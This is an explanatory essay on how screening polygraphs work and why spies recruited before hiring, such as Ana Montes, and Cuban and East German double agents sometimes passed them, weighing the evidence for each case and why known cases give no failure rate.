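# Polygraph screening and spies recruited before they were hired

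## How a screening polygraph works and whom it has to catch

A polygraph records a person's breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and skin conductance while an examiner asks yes-or-no questions. Police use it on suspects. Several American intelligence and defence agencies also use it on people who are not suspected of anything, such as job applicants and staff due for a new clearance or a periodic check. A test given this way, with no particular offence under investigation, is called a *screening polygraph*. Agencies use it partly to expose spies.

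There are two kinds of screening polygraph. The narrower one, the *counterintelligence-scope polygraph*, covers only national security topics: espionage, sabotage, terrorism, unreported foreign contacts and leaks of classified information. The broader one also covers crime, drugs and lies on security forms. *Security Executive Agent Directive 2* (2020), a set of rules from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), makes the narrower test the baseline for vetting across the executive branch.

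Some spies were already working for a foreign service when they joined the agency they later betrayed, and several of them passed its polygraph. Ana Montes is a well-documented example of a spy recruited before she was hired. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005), Cuban intelligence recruited her in late 1984, when she was a paralegal at the Justice Department. She joined the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) as an analyst in September 1985 and stayed until the FBI arrested her in September 2001. The way the test is conducted helps explain why someone like her is an unusual subject for it.

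### A session in order

*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council's review of the scientific evidence, grew out of a controversy over polygraph testing at the US Energy Department. An appendix describes how the department ran its sessions, which averaged about two and a half hours when no issues arose.

The examination began with an interview. The examiner obtained consent, explained the instrument, and went through every test question beforehand, discussing what it meant and taking the person's answer, so that no question would come as a surprise. The Department of Defense's *Directive Number 5210.48* (1984) forbade examiners to ask any question about the matter at issue that they had not already reviewed with the examinee.

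The interview also shapes the examinee's expectations. Some examiners run a demonstration in which the examinee picks a playing card or a number, denies having picked it, and watches the instrument expose the lie. These demonstrations sometimes involve deceiving the examinee, according to *Lie Detection and the Polygraph*, the opening chapter of the same National Academies review. The aim is to convince people that the machine will catch any lie because, on some theories of the polygraph, the fear of detection helps produce the response.

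The examiner then attaches one flexible tube round the upper chest and another round the abdomen to record breathing, plates on two fingers to measure skin conductance, and an ordinary blood-pressure cuff on the upper arm. The examinee answers each question yes or no. One run through the questions takes four to seven minutes, and a session can include many runs.

A racing pulse proves little by itself, because honest people get nervous too. The examiner therefore asks two kinds of question. A *relevant question* concerns the conduct being screened for, such as espionage. A *comparison question* concerns something else and provides a response to compare against. In one version, the examiner asks about minor wrongdoing that most people have committed, such as ever having stolen anything, and steers the examinee towards denying it. In the Energy Department's format, the Test for Espionage and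 Sabotage, the examiner openly told the examinee to lie, for instance by denying ever having told a lie in the first twenty years of life. In both versions, a truthful person should react more strongly to the comparison question, and a spy to the relevant one. The examiner bases the result on the difference between the two responses.

In that format, according to the National Research Council, the examiner rates the physiological measures for each question on a seven-position scale, adds up the ratings from all the charts, and interprets the total using thresholds set beforehand. The National Security Agency, however, was still using an older format with neutral questions ("Is today Friday?"), in which examiners typically judge the charts by eye. The council thought the older format unsuitable for scientific evaluation because the procedure can vary between examiners.

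A session can end in one of three opinions: no significant response, significant response, or no opinion when the data are too poor to judge. Some Defense Department tests use the labels "deception indicated" and "no deception indicated" instead. At the Energy Department, a peer, a supervisor and a quality-control examiner also evaluated the data.

After a bad chart, the examiner tells the person which topic gave trouble and asks what might explain it. The person may have misunderstood the question or may now remember taking a document home to finish a briefing. The examiner rewords the question to allow for the answer and asks it again. Under the Department of Defense's *Polygraph and Credibility Assessment (PCA) Procedures* (2010), examiners must stop when the conversation is getting nowhere and more testing offers no reasonable prospect of progress. The department can then treat the result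 as an investigative lead and temporarily suspend the person's access to secrets, but it cannot use that suspension as grounds for dismissal. National guidelines from 2017 also limit how agencies can use the results. According to ClearanceJobs' *ODNI must clarify polygraph policy* (2018), agencies cannot refuse or revoke a clearance on the examiner's reading of the charts without other significant information.

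The Department of Defense's *Annual Polygraph Report to Congress* for fiscal 1999 gives results for the 8,289 people who took the counterintelligence-scope test that year. Of these, 8,088 showed no significant response and disclosed nothing of substance. Another 189 admitted something, and further testing then settled the matter in their favour. Examiners could form no opinion on four. The remaining eight, about one in a thousand, still showed a significant response at the end, and all but one of them had made admissions. These figures make it hard to separate what the sensors found from what the interview drew out, and they don't show how many spies, if any, were among the 8,088.

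### What the examiner may ask

Examiners have little freedom over the relevant questions in the counterintelligence-scope test. In 2005 the Department of Defense Inspector General listed the six that departmental rules then permitted. In paraphrase, they ask whether the examinee:

- has ever spied on or sabotaged the United States;
- knows of anyone who is doing so;
- has ever had an approach from someone who wanted classified material passed or sold to unauthorised people;
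- has ever passed or sold such material;
- knows of anyone else who has;
- has had unauthorised contact with representatives of a foreign government.

These fit a serving officer with access to secret documents better than they fit an applicant. Someone who has agreed to spy but has not yet held any secrets could truthfully deny having passed any. It would be harder for that person to answer no honestly to the questions about espionage and foreign contacts. The Department of Defense has since organised the test around five topics, including terrorism. Its 2010 wording fits an applicant better, because the espionage topic covers whether anyone has ever approached, trained or tasked the person to spy.

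### Why screening differs from a specific-incident test

A *specific-incident test* is a polygraph test about one known event. If a file disappears from an office, for example, an examiner can ask each person who had a key whether they took it. The advantage of this test is that the examiner and the person being tested both know what would make an answer true. The examiner may also be able to use details that only the culprit could recognise. In a burglary case, the examiner can read out five possible points of entry and see whether the real one produces the strongest reaction.

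In screening, the examiner does not know what the person is hiding, or whether the person is hiding anything, so the questions have to be generic. A question about ever having revealed classified information to an unauthorised person covers both a sale to a foreign service and a careless remark at dinner. The National Research Council observed that examinees may believe they are lying when their answer is factually true, or believe they are telling the truth when it is false. It found no agency with clear and stable criteria for judging the answers. The test also depends on a contrast between relevant questions and comparison questions, and a vague relevant question looks a good deal like a comparison question. The National Academies trace this objection to a 1993 work by Murphy.

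Screening applicants is usually harder still, because the employer wants to know whether they will betray secrets in the future but can ask only about their past. It has to assume that someone who lies about old drug use, for example, is also more likely to spy. An applicant who already works for a foreign power is an exception, because that person is doing what the agency fears and knows that "no" is a lie. Vague questions are mostly a problem for honest people with imperfect memories. In theory, then, the test should work better on a spy than on most applicants, and the reasons for doubt concern what the spy brings to the session.

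### Three kinds of subject

A *penetration agent* is someone inside an institution who secretly works for a hostile intelligence service. Many become one after they are hired, through money trouble, a grievance or a change of conviction. These employees worked honestly at first. If the agency tested them in those years, it has charts from when their answers were true, along with old financial records and colleagues' recollections, and investigators can look for when something changed.

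The *pre-recruited agent* began working for a hostile service before joining the agency that gives the polygraph. The application form, the background investigation and the first polygraph all come after the recruitment, so the agency has no records from a loyal period to use for comparison. This does not affect the score, which is based on a contrast between questions within one session, but it matters to investigators who later read the file. The Department of Defense Inspector General recommended that defence agencies keep screening charts for at least 35 years, partly to allow later comparison, but even the earliest chart of a pre-recruited agent was recorded after the agent became a spy.

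An agent recruited before being hired also has time to prepare. They can expect the test from the day they consider applying and can, to some extent, choose where to apply, whereas an employee who turns mid-career may face a test that was already scheduled. Montes knew in 1985 that the DIA did not test applicants, while the CIA and the National Security Agency did. This does not prove that she chose the DIA to avoid a polygraph, but she had that option.

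A foreign service can help a pre-recruited agent prepare before the first test, while an employee who turns can get the same help once a service has taken them on. Part of the polygraph's power comes from people's belief in it, and the National Academies warn that if its successes depend on that belief alone, it would fail with well-trained spies who know its limits. The National Research Council was also concerned about *countermeasures*, meaning anything an examinee does to change the result, because the people with the strongest motive and the most resources to use them well are the major security threats.

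The term *double agent* here means a foreign source whom an intelligence service believes it has recruited but who works for the other side. A double agent need never apply for a job or hold a clearance, so the Department of Defense tests sources under its issue-based examinations, which are separate from personnel screening and have looser formalities. For example, written consent is not compulsory in operations with human sources. The difficulty is still similar to that of the pre-recruited agent. If the hostile service sent the source in the first place, the source has been deceiving whoever runs them since the relationship began.

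### The vocabulary of error

A shop's exit gate, which sounds when someone carries out goods with the security tag still on, illustrates the terms for a test's mistakes. Suppose 1,000 customers leave in a day and ten of them are stealing. The gate sounds for eight of the ten, so its *sensitivity*, the share of guilty people it flags, is 80 per cent. The two it misses are *false negatives*. It also sounds for fifty of the 990 honest customers, perhaps because a cashier forgot to take a tag off. These are *false positives*. The *base rate* is the share of customers who are stealing, here one in a hundred.

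The base rate, the share of customers who steal, doesn't depend on how good the gate is, but it affects how likely a person who sets off the alarm is to be a thief. In a town where only one customer in 1,000 steals, the same gate would still stop about fifty honest people a day and at most one thief.

A false negative on a polygraph is a deceptive examinee who passes, and a false positive is a truthful one who fails. The National Research Council presumed that spies are extremely rare among the people agencies test, which affects how strongly a pass indicates that someone is not a spy. It judged the polygraph too inaccurate for agencies to rely on in employee screening.

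A test's sensitivity is measured on a particular group of people and may be different for others. A shop's security gate that stops eight in ten customers who forgot to pay may stop far fewer professional thieves. Most of the laboratory evidence on the polygraph comes from volunteers who lied about a mock crime that an experimenter had arranged shortly before, and who had little to lose if caught. Their results may be a poor guide to how well the polygraph detects an applicant who has been a foreign agent for a year.

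## Case reports: employees who were already spies when tested

Five people come up repeatedly in arguments over whether a spy can pass a screening polygraph. By most accounts, all five had begun secretly working for foreigners before they joined the agency that tested them. An official inquiry confirms that Ana Montes passed. The claim that the other four passed comes from newspapers, the spy's own memories or lists by opponents of the test.

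| Person | Began secret work | Joined | Polygraph | How exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana Montes | 1984, for Cuba | DIA, 1985 | March 1994, passed | Matched a profile of an unknown Cuban agent, 2000 |
| Karl Koecher | Early 1960s, for Czechoslovakia | CIA, 1973 | Date unclear, reportedly passed | Probably a tip from a Soviet-bloc source |
| Larry Wu-tai Chin | 1940s, for the Chinese Communists (investigators' belief) | US government, 1940s; later the CIA | Dates unclear, reportedly passed, then failed | Defector, 1985 |
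| Leandro Aragoncillo | Before 2004, for Philippine politicians | FBI, 2004 | April 2004, reportedly passed | His own enquiries about a detained friend, 2005 |
| Alexander Yuk Ching Ma | By 2001, for China | FBI, 2004 | Before hiring, reportedly passed | FBI already knew |

### Ana Montes

In the summer of 1984, a fellow student at Johns Hopkins University asked Montes to translate Spanish news articles about Nicaragua for some friends. The translations were actually for a Cuban intelligence officer. At a dinner in New York that December, she agreed without hesitation to work with the Cubans, and in March 1985 she travelled to Cuba through Madrid and Prague. The Department of Defense Inspector General, whose staff read more than 40 transcripts of her debriefings, found that she acted out of hostility to American policy in Latin America, not greed. She said she would have refused payment.

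Montes's job at the Justice Department gave her little that Cuba could use, so she looked for one with better access. She applied to the DIA in June 1985, and to other organizations, including the Naval Investigative Service, which turned her down. Montes always insisted that the Cubans had no part in choosing the DIA, but her lawyer stated during plea negotiations in 2002 that they had picked the agency as a target and helped her with the application. DIA security staff interviewed her, checked her records and let her start on 30 September. The agency did not polygraph applicants, and was only starting to set up a polygraph unit that month.

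Montes may still have expected a test. Prosecutors accuse Marta Rita Velazquez of introducing her to Cuban intelligence and going with her to Cuba. Velazquez's indictment, in a passage quoted in Courthouse News' *U.S. Claims State Dept. Official Was Cuban Spy*, alleges that in about early April 1985 the two women asked the Cuban service for "practice" polygraphs so that they could pass any test they faced in later government jobs. No court has examined this claim. Velazquez had stayed outside the United States since 2002 and was living in Stockholm, according to a 2013 U.S. Department of Justice press release, *Unsealed Indictment Charges Former U.S. Federal Employee with Conspiracy to Commit Espionage*. The allegation covers only the request, but *Ignoring Science After Cuban Spy Ana Belen Montes Beat the Polygraph*, an article on a website that campaigns against the test, presents it as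 fact that the women received training.

Before her first polygraph, Montes passed two rounds of ordinary vetting, although both turned up problems. In 1986 background investigators found that she had claimed a master's degree that her university had not yet awarded. Officials disagreed about whether this was a security or personnel matter, and approved her access to secrets anyway. In 1991 she admitted giving false information about her past on her original application, but denied any involvement with a hostile intelligence service. The reviewer worried about her tendency to "twist the truth", but the lie was six years old and she kept her clearance. A few months later she used privacy law to obtain her own security file, photographed the investigators' reports and gave them to the Cubans.

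The DIA polygraphed Ana Montes in March 1994, according to Scott Carmichael, a DIA investigator who helped hunt for her. An article on a campaign site quotes his book as saying that she completed the counterintelligence-scope test "seemingly with flying colors". By then she had been spying for more than nine years. She had met Cuban handlers around Washington every two or three weeks since about 1986, so she had probably seen one within the past month. If the examiner kept to the six questions that departmental rules allowed, she had to lie knowingly in answer to most of them.

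The evidence that Montes passed is good. *Cuban spy passed polygraph at least once* (Johnson, 2002), in the Miami Herald, reported that her lawyer, Plato Cacheris, said so publicly in March 2002. The DIA would not confirm that it had tested her. Three years later the Inspector General confirmed that she had passed one polygraph examination in the years up to 1994. Censors have blacked out nearly everything under the heading "Montes Encounters and Beats the Polygraph" in the Inspector General's report, so outsiders cannot learn from it how the examination went.

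Her charts are probably gone too. The Inspector General found that the DIA did not keep screening charts permanently, and that a departmental regulation called for results to be destroyed within three months of the end of an investigation. Censors removed the sentences about her own charts but left a statement that something "may have provided valuable insight" for comparison with the tests she took after her arrest. That wording makes most sense if nobody had the charts any longer, so their loss is a fairly safe inference.

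Without the charts, a second examiner cannot rescore the test, so nobody can say why she passed. Her body may have reacted too little to the questions about espionage, or she may have used countermeasures. The charts may also have shown a reaction that the examiner misread or that she explained away in conversation. The first possibility would be a weakness in the method, and the last would be a single examiner's mistake.

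The missing charts also mattered after her arrest. Her plea agreement required her to take polygraphs so that the government could check whether she was telling the truth about her spying. Drew Richardson, a retired FBI agent who had written his doctoral dissertation on polygraph research, told Johnson it was "incredibly ironic" to require this of someone who had already beaten the machine. Her 1994 charts would have given the new examiners a recording of her telling known lies about espionage, which examiners rarely have.

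The Inspector General nevertheless called the DIA's polygraph programme effective, citing the agency's good results in annual inspections by the Department of Defense Polygraph Institute. Those inspections showed that the agency complied with policy and met federal standards. Montes's case suggests that compliance is a poor measure of whether a programme catches spies.

Other people raised the suspicions that led to her arrest. In April 1996 a colleague reported her to DIA security. His reasons included a meeting she had arranged between American officials and a Washington think tank on the day before Cuba shot down aircraft belonging to the exile group Brothers to the Rescue. A DIA agent interviewed her that November. She relaxed once she understood what the interview was about, and the agent could not substantiate the complaint. It is unclear from the published text whether her clean polygraph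 from two years earlier counted in her favour.

By 1998 the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent, who it thought most likely worked at the CIA. One promising lead was a trip to the American naval base at Guantanamo, but the military routinely destroyed air travel records after six months. According to Spyscape's *Ana Montes*, which draws on a book by the journalist Jim Popkin, an analyst at the National Security Agency grew frustrated with the stalled case and tipped off the DIA. DIA agents began focusing on Montes in September 2000. On 13 October they showed the FBI how well she fitted the profile, and the FBI arrested her eleven months later. The Inspector General doubted that polygraph records would have helped much in the search.

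### Karl Koecher

Czechoslovak intelligence trained Koecher to infiltrate the CIA. In *The "Rino" Case*, Žáček (2022) reconstructed the operation from the agent file that survives in Prague. State Security opened the file in early 1963, and in September 1965 it sent Koecher and his wife Hana abroad with orders to infiltrate American intelligence. He settled in New York, studied at Columbia University and worked for Radio Free Europe, an American-backed broadcaster to the Soviet bloc.

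In recorded interviews published as *Karel Köcher* by the Czech oral-history archive Paměť národa, Koecher remembers preparing by spending an afternoon on a lie detector in Prague. A psychiatrist at an Interior Ministry clinic had built the machine himself with vacuum tubes. An American corporal who had defected to Czechoslovakia helped him. The corporal had worked as an assistant at polygraph interrogations, so the Czechoslovak service had at least some first-hand knowledge of how Americans ran the test.

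His account is good evidence that a foreign service rehearsed an agent, although he has an obvious interest in presenting himself as a skilled deceiver. He recorded the interviews in 2007 and 2020, some four decades or more after the events. The account is much weaker evidence that he passed the CIA's test. His remark that "I don't think I could fool them anymore" implies that he once did, but he does not describe the test or give its date or questions. Opponents of the polygraph list him among the spies who beat it. Even if he did, one afternoon's practice may not have been the reason, since people can pass without any practice.

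It is also unclear what he was hiding when the CIA tested him. Officers in Prague broke off contact in September 1971 because he refused to come home, and they assumed he thought they had written him off. They learned only in early 1973, by reading his letters to relatives, that he had found a government job in Washington. An officer visited him on 25 July 1973, and he agreed to start again. Koecher later told his handlers that he had worked at the Pentagon from February until September of that year, and that a CIA official had then invited him for a talk. Time's *Picking Up the Czech*, a news report on his arrest, also dates his CIA employment from 1973.

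If the CIA tested him before July, he was a former agent with no current contact, but if it tested him in the autumn, he had recently agreed to spy again. Denying that he had ever worked for a foreign service would have been a lie in either case, while denying that he was currently working for one might have been true in the spring and false a few months later.

When Koecher resurfaced in an American government office, the Czechoslovak service's headquarters considered that he might have changed sides and been planted by the Americans. It had no other source against which to check what he said about the CIA. Koecher recalls that in 1976 Oleg Kalugin, a senior Soviet KGB officer, accused him of working for the Americans and wanted the Czechoslovak service to get rid of him. Koecher says he served only his own values. He clearly concealed his links with Prague from the CIA, but nobody involved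 seems to have been sure where his loyalty lay.

According to Žáček, he worked in a unit that transcribed conversations the CIA had secretly recorded, and he told Prague and Moscow about wiretaps in Bogota, Beirut and elsewhere and gave them the names of dozens of colleagues. The head of the KGB valued his information at $20,000.

The FBI arrested Koecher in November 1984. According to Time, he had signed a statement a few days earlier admitting that he had copied a secret CIA document and passed it on. Koecher believes that someone in Soviet-bloc intelligence betrayed him, and he suspects Kalugin. He reasons that the Americans asked only about his years at the CIA and seemed to know nothing of his later work, which suggests a source whose knowledge stopped in 1976. This is a guess, but he doesn't mention a polygraph playing any part in his exposure.

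### Larry Wu-tai Chin

Chin worked as an analyst and translator for the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, the branch of the CIA that monitored foreign media. His career as a spy was probably the longest of the five, though its beginning is uncertain. Marcus and Pichirallo reported in the Washington Post, in *Chin Believed Planted in U.S. as Spy* (1985), that investigators believed the Chinese Communists had trained him in the early 1940s and then planted him in the American government. At his trial, prosecutors accused him of handing over classified information since 1949, according to Murphy, in *Lesson in Intelligence Gathering*. The dating was still vague after his arrest, and the Washington Times' *Polygraph tests take it on the Chin* (1986) put his service to China at "30 or even 40 years".

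Little information is available about Chin's polygraphs. Johnson wrote in 2002 that Chin "beat the polygraph exams he was administered", but gave no dates or questions. Salon (1999) reported that he passed at first and eventually failed, once investigators had a great deal of other evidence against him. The two accounts are compatible if Johnson meant only the earlier tests. However, Salon mentions the tests only in passing, and it dates the arrest of another spy, Aldrich Ames, to 1995 instead of 1994. It is unclear which CIA test Chin passed or how long he had been working for China when he took it.

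If Chin did fail a late test, this would not show that polygraph screening works. An examiner who already has strong evidence that a man is a spy may question him harder and be more inclined to read his charts as deceptive. The man may also realise that he has been found out. In routine screening, the examiner has no such evidence and the subject has good reason to feel safe.

Newspaper reports that someone "passed" or "failed" also need careful reading. Salon listed Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, alongside Chin as another alleged spy who had first passed and then failed. No court convicted Lee of espionage, so his result cannot count as a false negative. The National Research Council devoted an appendix of its 2003 review to his case because claims about whether he had passed were central to the press coverage and had become part of what the council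 called a myth. Chin's case has no comparable official account to check the newspaper reports against.

According to *The Chinese Communist Party had a mole in the US government* (2023), an article on the popular military website We Are The Mighty, a senior Chinese intelligence official defected to the United States in 1985 and identified Chin as a spy. By then, American agencies had employed Chin for decades.

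### Two men the FBI hired in 2004

Leandro Aragoncillo was a retired Marine who had worked in the Vice President's office at the White House. He later admitted passing classified documents to politicians in the Philippines, first from the White House and then from the FBI, which hired him as an intelligence analyst in 2004. Critics of the polygraph say that he passed the bureau's pre-employment test on 26 April of that year. If so, the test failed to detect that he had recently been leaking secrets. He was only loosely a pre-recruited agent, because his contacts were current and former officials with their own political aims, and no intelligence service had recruited and trained him.

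He came under suspicion in 2005 after he approached immigration officials on behalf of a detained friend, a former Philippine police officer. The FBI then checked his computer use and found that he had been searching for documents unrelated to his work. The Bureau had all the records it needed to catch him but no reason to look at them until he drew attention to himself.

The FBI knew about Alexander Yuk Ching Ma's Chinese contacts when it hired him in 2004, federal prosecutors said when his case ended in 2024, although critics have counted him among the spies who beat its polygraph. Ma had been a CIA officer in the 1980s, and in 2001 he took part in meetings in Hong Kong at which Chinese intelligence officers received classified information. The FBI's Honolulu office hired him as a contract linguist and gave him work at a separate site where it could watch him and investigate his contacts.

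His pass therefore does not count against the test. The FBI wanted him inside, so a bad result would not necessarily have kept him out, and it might have spoiled the plan by alerting him. For years, his hiring looked to outsiders like a screening failure. Other cases in which an agency has not explained what it knew could be misleading in the same way.

### Why the cases give no failure rate

Montes's case alone proves that a practising spy can pass a screening polygraph. Together, the cases suggest that spies pass both with and without special preparation. Koecher rehearsed, and Montes allegedly asked to. The accounts of Chin and Aragoncillo mention no rehearsal, though they may have rehearsed without anyone recording it.

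Polygraph screening can also miss employees who become spies after they are hired. Aldrich Ames was already a CIA officer when he began selling secrets to Moscow, and he passed two polygraphs while doing so. An unnamed official told Johnson that the charts had indicated deception and that nobody pursued it.

These cases can't be used to work out how often spies pass, because there is no count of how many spies the agencies have tested. The known cases are also skewed toward spies who passed. An agency usually turns away an applicant who fails, perhaps over an unexplained reaction or an admission about drugs, and may never find out that a foreign service sent them. If an agency tests every applicant and rejects everyone who fails, every spy it hires will have passed, however good the test is.

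The number of known cases is weak evidence of how well the polygraph detects spies. Suppose that foreign services send 100 agents to apply for jobs over several decades. If the polygraph stops 95 of them, five get in, and investigators might eventually catch all five. If it stops nobody, all 100 get in, and investigators might catch only five. Either way, newspapers would report on five spies who beat the polygraph, even though its sensitivity was 95 per cent in the first case and zero in the second.

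The case reports also leave out spies who were never caught. Montes worked at the DIA for sixteen years, and one defence counterintelligence official told the Inspector General that "the only reason we caught her is because we got lucky". If catching spies depends that much on luck, the publicly known cases are a small and unrepresentative share of the spies who passed a polygraph.

Montes took her polygraph test long after she joined the DIA, so failing it could have led to an investigation and perhaps an arrest, which the agency would have had on record as a success. An agency that tests current employees could in principle count the spies it catches as well as the misses it later learns about, but it still wouldn't know about spies who passed and were never discovered.

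A better estimate would require someone to reveal a whole group of agents at once, both those who had failed the test and those who had passed. Defectors occasionally come close to this. In 1987 a Cuban intelligence officer defected and told the Americans about operations that included a double-agent programme that Cuba had been running against their agencies since 1978.

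## Case reports: foreign sources who were double agents from the start

Major Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban officer who defected in 1987, exposed Cubans who had posed as willing to spy on their own government for the CIA while working for Cuban intelligence. They had never applied for an American job, but many meant to deceive the CIA from the first meeting, much as Montes meant to deceive the DIA. The CIA used the polygraph to check its foreign sources, and these double agents far outnumbered the known spies on American staff who had been recruited before they were hired.

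That practice goes back to a 1951 proposal, according to *CIA and the Polygraph* (2017) by John Sullivan, a CIA examiner from 1968 to 1999. He writes that the tests were meant to verify that sources were genuine and their information accurate. Alan Trabue, who joined the polygraph unit in 1972, recalls in The History Reader's *The Evolution of CIA Polygraphy* that almost a third of its posts were then overseas, to help validate recruited spies.

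Like an employee who was already a spy when hired, a double agent knows what the examiner is looking for, so a large group of double agents should be a fair test of the polygraph. However, most accounts of these agents omit who was tested and what the results were.

### Cuba

On 6 June 1987, Aspillaga took a car from the Cuban embassy in Czechoslovakia, drove to Vienna and gave himself up to American diplomats. He was 40 and had worked in Cuban intelligence since he was 15. The newspaper columnists Anderson and Van Atta reported in *CIA, Cubans in Looking-Glass War* and a companion column that he told the CIA nearly every spy it had recruited in Cuba since the early 1960s had been a double agent. Their CIA sources believed him because he gave so many names and dates. The sources also said that the double agents' fabrications had reached Presidents Ford, Carter and Reagan.

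In a September 1987 Miami Herald report, which the CIA filed with Anderson and Van Atta's columns, a former American counterintelligence official warned that Aspillaga might be misleading his hosts. The official thought Aspillaga sounded "more like a cop" than a senior counterintelligence officer. Aspillaga claimed to have taken part in at least 55 double-agent operations against the CIA. The Department of Defense Inspector General later accepted the main point of his account, calling the Cuban double-agent programme "highly effective".

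The Cuban government also confirmed much of the story. In July 1987 it began broadcasting a television series that showed people it identified as American diplomats picking up bags and dropping off electronic gear in the woods outside Havana. Ten self-described double agents, including an airline cabin inspector, a tuna boat captain and a bank official, then held a press conference, which the Los Angeles Times covered in *Duped CIA, ‘Double Agents’ Claim*. They displayed radios and hollow rocks that they said came from the CIA, and one said the agency had awarded him a medal.

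All ten said they had been working for Cuban intelligence before they made contact with the CIA. They were unreliable on other subjects. For example, they accused the CIA of spreading dengue fever in Cuba, and their only evidence was that their CIA contacts had asked about health conditions. The film and the equipment are better evidence than their statements. The newspaper's account of the press conference does not mention polygraphs.

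Estimates of the number of false sources differ. Brian Latell, a veteran CIA analyst, put it at four dozen in his book, according to MercoPress' *Fidel Castro an unchallenged master-spy, admits veteran CIA analyst in a book* (2012). Painter's *How the CIA burned its fingers*, a review of a book published in Havana, gives the Cuban side's figure as 27, which probably covers only the agents whom Cuba chose to reveal. The Inspector General gave no number and dated the programme from 1978 to 1987, but the deception seems to have started earlier, because one of the ten at the press conference said the CIA had recruited her in Spain in 1976.

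It is also unclear how many of the four dozen were double agents from the start. Aspillaga said that some had been loyal to Castro all along and that Cuban intelligence had turned others later. The CIA's *Castros Secrets*, a review of Latell's book, likewise describes Cuba "flipping" existing CIA agents and "dangling" new ones for the agency to recruit. Only the dangled agents resemble employees who were already spies when they were hired. If a source was honest when tested and changed sides afterwards, the polygraph result was correct.

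### The Cuban source whom Trabue passed

The best evidence that a Cuban double agent passed a polygraph comes from Trabue, who tested him. In a memoir chapter titled "Castro's Buddy Beats the Box", as quoted in the anti-polygraph website's *Book Review*, Trabue describes giving a very thorough examination to a Cuban whom the CIA had recruited. He found the results "clearly and unmistakably nondeceptive" and was confident in his decision to pass the man.

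This account deserves more weight than most claims about spies who passed, because an examiner has little reason to invent a mistake of his own. Carelessness is also not an obvious explanation for the mistake. Goulden (2015), reviewing the memoir for the Washington Times, reported that several retired officers who had seen Trabue at work called him "a professional's professional".

*Ignoring Science After Cuban Spy Ana Belen Montes Beat the Polygraph* names the source as Nicolas Sirgado, an officer of the Cuban Interior Ministry who died in 2013. This identification comes from the campaigners, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the test, which the examiner reported.

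It is not known whether Montes's examiner saw a reaction and discounted it. Trabue said he saw no sign of deception, which suggests either a weakness in the method or countermeasures he did not notice.

Carmichael, the DIA investigator from the Montes case, claims much more broadly in his book that "agent after agent defeated CIA polygraph examinations" in Cuba (quoted in *Ignoring Science*). He worked for a different agency, and the quoted passage contains no names, dates or numbers. He may well have heard this from people who knew, but the passage doesn't show how many agents he means.

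Another double agent, Juan Manuel Rodriguez Camejo, said he had spent about seven years on the CIA's payroll while working for Cuba. He tried to defect in 1990, and American officials rejected him as a security risk. He told the Los Angeles Times from a federal cell, "Let them bring their lie detectors!" (*Cuban Spy Attempts to Defect, Is Rejected as Risk to U.S. Security*, 1990). The article does not report whether the CIA had tested him during those seven years.

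### East Germany

Benjamin Fischer, a former chief historian of the CIA, argued in an intelligence journal that the agency failed even more completely in East Germany. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure*, he found that every agent the CIA recruited there was really working for the Stasi, the East German security service. He counted nearly 100 false recruits across East Germany, Cuba and the Soviet Union (later Russia). The article gives no separate figure for East Germany, but if about four dozen of the recruits were Cuban, roughly 50 came from the other countries combined.

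Fischer had a grievance against the CIA, which he sued in 1996, alleging that it had mistreated him for criticising its handling of the Ames case. But he is not the only source for his conclusion. Markus Wolf, the East German spymaster, wrote in his memoirs that by the late 1980s every CIA agent in the country had either worked for his side from the start or switched to it. Two former Stasi officers, Klaus Eichner and Andreas Dobbert, claimed in a 2009 book that the Stasi had detected every CIA operation on East German soil.

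Retired spies have an obvious interest in boasting, but senior American intelligence officials conceded much the same thing. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, said that double agents in Cuba and East Germany had "duped" the agency. Bobby Ray Inman, a former deputy director, said the problem had lasted more than 20 years.

Wolf's people identified a CIA officer in West Germany who was recruiting East Germans, and sent him agents who were doubles from the start. The Washington Free Beacon's article does not report whether any of them took a polygraph. The case is good evidence that the CIA's vetting of its sources failed, but it does not show which part of the vetting failed.

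### The successes Sullivan reports

Sullivan's main example of the polygraph working comes from the Korean War. The South Koreans had been sending teams of agents into North Korea to gather intelligence. A new CIA chief arrived in Seoul in 1951 and ordered polygraphs for returning team members and others involved. The CIA learned that the Chinese had taken over the operation and that many of the agents were dead or working for the other side. It then greatly expanded its testing of foreign agents and posted examiners overseas.

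Sullivan joined the agency 17 years later, so his account is secondhand, and he cites no record of the operation. He does not report how many people the examiners tested, how many failed or how many confessed. The agents also seem to have changed sides during their missions, unlike someone who set out to deceive the CIA. Still, the order seems to have covered all the returning agents, whether or not anyone suspected them. If the results survive, they could provide the kind of figures missing from the Cuban and East German cases.

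His second example is closer to a pre-recruited agent. In 1979, he writes, a CIA examiner caught a Czech double agent who had worked with the FBI for four years and had trained to beat the polygraph. The United States deported the man and two of his colleagues. In *A Rejoinder on Polygraph*, a letter published by the Federation of American Scientists, Sullivan says that he himself caught a trained Czech double agent in a test he ran for Aldrich Ames, who had not yet begun spying for Moscow. This is probably the same case. Sullivan adds that he identified a second double agent among Ames's agents.

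Sullivan is a first-hand witness in this case, but he has a professional reputation to defend. He also criticises the CIA for treating honest people badly in later years, so he is not simply an advocate. He cites no official record of the Czech case, only his own memoir, but the expulsion of three people should have left evidence that a historian could check.

Other evidence makes the training plausible. Koecher remembered a practice session in Prague. The Federation of American Scientists' *Book Review* of a dictionary by the intelligence writer Nigel West repeats West's claim that an American sergeant defected to Czechoslovakia in 1965 and that some Soviet officers later trained on a stolen polygraph. If Sullivan's account is right, preparation does not guarantee a pass. It is unclear whether the man had passed any earlier test during his four years with the FBI.

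### How testing a source differs from testing an employee

The CIA needed examiners who spoke foreign languages and recruited them from its own clandestine service. It was only starting to do this in 1951, so the tests in Korea probably involved interpreters, though Sullivan does not mention any. An interpreter adds a delay, and a subject who understands some English hears every question twice. Both could blur the contrast between relevant and comparison questions, but it is hard to guess whether that would help a liar.

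Some examiners came from the clandestine service, the part of the CIA that had recruited the sources. If a source's test goes badly, the case officer who recruited and runs that source stands to lose both the source and the credit for finding them. Nobody has a comparable stake in whether one job applicant out of thousands passes. Fischer blamed careerism at the CIA for the double-agent failures. Sullivan reports that the agency fired seven examiners in the late 1980s for rigging tests so that people would pass, but he does not say whether any of those people were foreign sources.

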